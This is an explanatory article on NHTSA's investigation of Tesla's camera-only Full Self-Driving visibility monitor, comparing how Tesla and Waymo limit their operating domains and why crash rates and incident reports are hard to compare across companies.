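Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses only cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, it added what is in effect a domain monitor for visibility, software that detects when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warns the driver.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

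A late warning is of little use to the driver. At 100 km/h a car covers 28 metres a second, so a driver who needs two seconds to look up and brake travels 56 metres before the car begins to slow.

Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In 2024, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain these alert changes and provide any studies of their effect on drivers.

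In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, which Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 further requests, with answers due by 12 August. The agency was still calling the problem an "alleged defect" when it sent the letter.

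In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for much of the evidence missing from published research on monitors. It wants counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed conditions for each version of the monitor, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it tried to reduce false braking. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would be part of the component domain of Tesla's vision system. If Tesla has them, they would show whether the company knew where its system stopped working. Much of the answer may stay confidential, because the letter allows Tesla to request confidentiality.

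Whether the nine crashes happened inside the ODD depends on which of Tesla's statements one accepts. The letter quotes the company as saying that FSD "works wherever it's available" and can drive in "whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that it "can operate in all conditions". Taken literally, those statements put glare, fog and dust inside the ODD. Tesla's website says in smaller print that the driver must actively supervise, which describes the driver's duty but sets no limit on visibility.

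### A service area or a driver

Waymo and Tesla limit their systems in different ways. Waymo owns every car and decides which areas it serves and which roads the cars may use, so it can withdraw the whole fleet from a type of road within a day, as it did with freeways. Tesla sells FSD to private owners for use almost anywhere, so the driver has to enforce most of its ODD, for example by deciding whether a foggy road is suitable.

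A supervising driver can effectively limit when the system drives, which is an advantage over a robotaxi. At the burst water main, someone supervising FSD could read the board, work out whom the man was beckoning and take over, even if no engineer had listed the scene in advance.

The driver is less suited to judging what the cameras can detect. A driver wearing sunglasses may see well enough into a low sun and have no reason to suspect that the software cannot. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Months of uneventful driving and advertisements that describe FSD as giving back "time & energy" are unlikely to make such a driver more watchful.

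A manufacturer can also enforce limits in software on a Level 2 system. Tesla could stop FSD from starting in dense fog, or have it hand over to the driver earlier when the sun is low. Either would require a monitor that reliably detects these conditions, and NHTSA is investigating how reliable Tesla's monitor is.

Tesla now also operates without a driver. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the company began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The agency is auditing how Tesla certified them against federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition, based on three videos, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in those zones. The agency is still evaluating the petition.

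The crash record of supervised cars is weak evidence of how safe a driverless service would be, because it reflects both the software and the driver. Suppose supervised cars crash once in 5 million miles, and drivers prevent 99 of every 100 crashes the software would otherwise cause. Without the drivers, the same software would crash once in 50,000 miles.

### Why a crash rate belongs to its domain

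Waymo's incidents should be weighed against its more than 200 million driverless miles. According to an opinion piece, *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that the company's robotaxis were involved in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Tsipursky does not give the miles or crash rates behind this figure, or the cities and roads it covers, so readers cannot use it to predict the number of crashes in a new city.

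Even with those figures, the result would apply to the mix of conditions in which Waymo's cars had driven. A fleet's overall crash rate is

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

where s is the share of miles driven in each kind of condition and r is the crash rate there. In a new city the shares change, and so may the rates. The following figures, in crashes per million miles, are invented to show how much the shares alone can matter.

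| | City streets | Freeways | Service with 95% of miles on streets | Service with 30% of miles on streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.85 | 1.90 |
| Robotaxis | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| Difference | −70% | +50% | −68% | −26% |

The first service could accurately report 68 per cent fewer crashes, even though its cars crash more often than human drivers on freeways. If it expanded into suburbs where most miles are on freeways, the reduction would shrink to 26 per cent with the same software. A company can show this difference by publishing separate crash rates for each kind of road, but the rates for rarer kinds would have wide margins of error because they are based on few miles.

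A fleet that has never driven in snow has no rate r for snow, and its record in Phoenix cannot be used to estimate one for Chicago. Excluding conditions also affects the comparison with human drivers. If robotaxis stay off roads that may flood, a fair benchmark has to leave out human crashes on those roads in that weather. Otherwise, the robotaxis would look safer partly because they avoided those trips.

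Waymo's domain changed during 2026. It restricted freeway driving for five weeks in May and June, and it removed some wet-weather driving starting in April. A single rate for the year would therefore combine several domains and several software versions.

Crash rates also leave out most of the behaviour in the three Waymo recalls. The school-bus defect caused no collisions, so it did not affect the 68 per cent figure. Tsipursky notes that crash statistics also miss vehicles that block emergency responders. In July 2026 NHTSA warned that it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. A fleet can crash much less often than people do and still respond badly to an officer's signals, because those situations make up a tiny share of its miles.

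### Which component failed

The public evidence does not show that a foundation model caused any of these cases. NHTSA's recall form has a field for the component involved, and in all three reports Waymo names its whole automated driving system. Waymo left the field for the cause blank in all three, although the school-bus report elsewhere traces the defect to a method for predicting what other road users will do. That report does not say what kind of model makes the predictions.

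The report on the construction-zone recall does not establish what role, if any, the VLM played. Waymo has described its VLM as an adviser for scenes that are hard to interpret, and a half-closed freeway seems a likely example. The VLM may have misread the cones, or interpreted them correctly but had too little influence on the path. The software may also never have used it. Each possibility would call for a different remedy. The report also does not show any successes, such as closures that the cars avoided only because of the VLM.

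Tesla's reports can reveal even less. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the federal reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars stopped because a driver was not responding, because of a false alarm or for some other reason, or whether they had left their domain. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports the same obstacle in records of further deaths.

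In the visibility inquiry, NHTSA counts FSD as "engaged" in a crash if it was on at any time in the preceding 15 seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers more than 400 metres in that time, so the count can include crashes in which the driver had already taken over. The rule is sensible because a driver who takes over one second before an impact has no real chance to avoid it, but a crash counted under the rule was not necessarily caused by the software.

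Incident counts are also hard to compare between companies. Waymo owns its cars and can search their recordings, and the bus in the January incident carried cameras that film passing vehicles. In a district without such cameras, the same behaviour might leave no public record. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes among 2.4 million Teslas and the 12 citations among 3,067 Waymo cars are therefore different kinds of event, found by different means, and comparing their rates does not show which system is safer.

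Such reports would be far more useful if companies added the software version, whether the conditions were inside the ODD, and whether a general model's output had influenced the path. Waymo should be able to supply the first two from its own records. The third is harder to determine where the VLM passes vectors to the planner, but engineers could replay the recorded scene without the VLM's output and report whether the car still drove between the cones.
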